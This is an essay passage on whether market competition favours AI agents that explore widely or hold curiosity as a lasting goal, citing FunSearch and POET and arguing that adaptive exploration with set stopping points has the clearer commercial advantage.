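Competition could favour more exploration because trying more things finds better solutions. FunSearch, a program that looks for new mathematical results by writing code, needed about a million iterations to find a useful method for packing items into bins, according to Sheth and colleagues. Developers with more computing power can run more searches like this. But how much a system explores is weak evidence of its motive, since it can make a million attempts at one problem without seeking novelty.

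Adaptive exploration has a clearer commercial advantage, because the agent explores widely when it knows little and stops when further exploration isn't worth the cost. Recursive's system, which uses each result to choose its next experiment, is at least partly adaptive. A developer whose agents stop at the right time spends less on every task, so it has a reason to limit exploration this way even if its rivals do not.

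An agent with curiosity as a lasting goal would keep seeking novelty even when this made it worse at its task. Competition should work against such agents where customers can measure results. It might favour them in basic research, where the value of a discovery can take decades to become clear and a developer might reward novelty because it has nothing better to reward. Even there, the developer could put the preference for novelty into the process that picks research questions, as POET did with its environments, and give each agent a question to answer and a stopping point.
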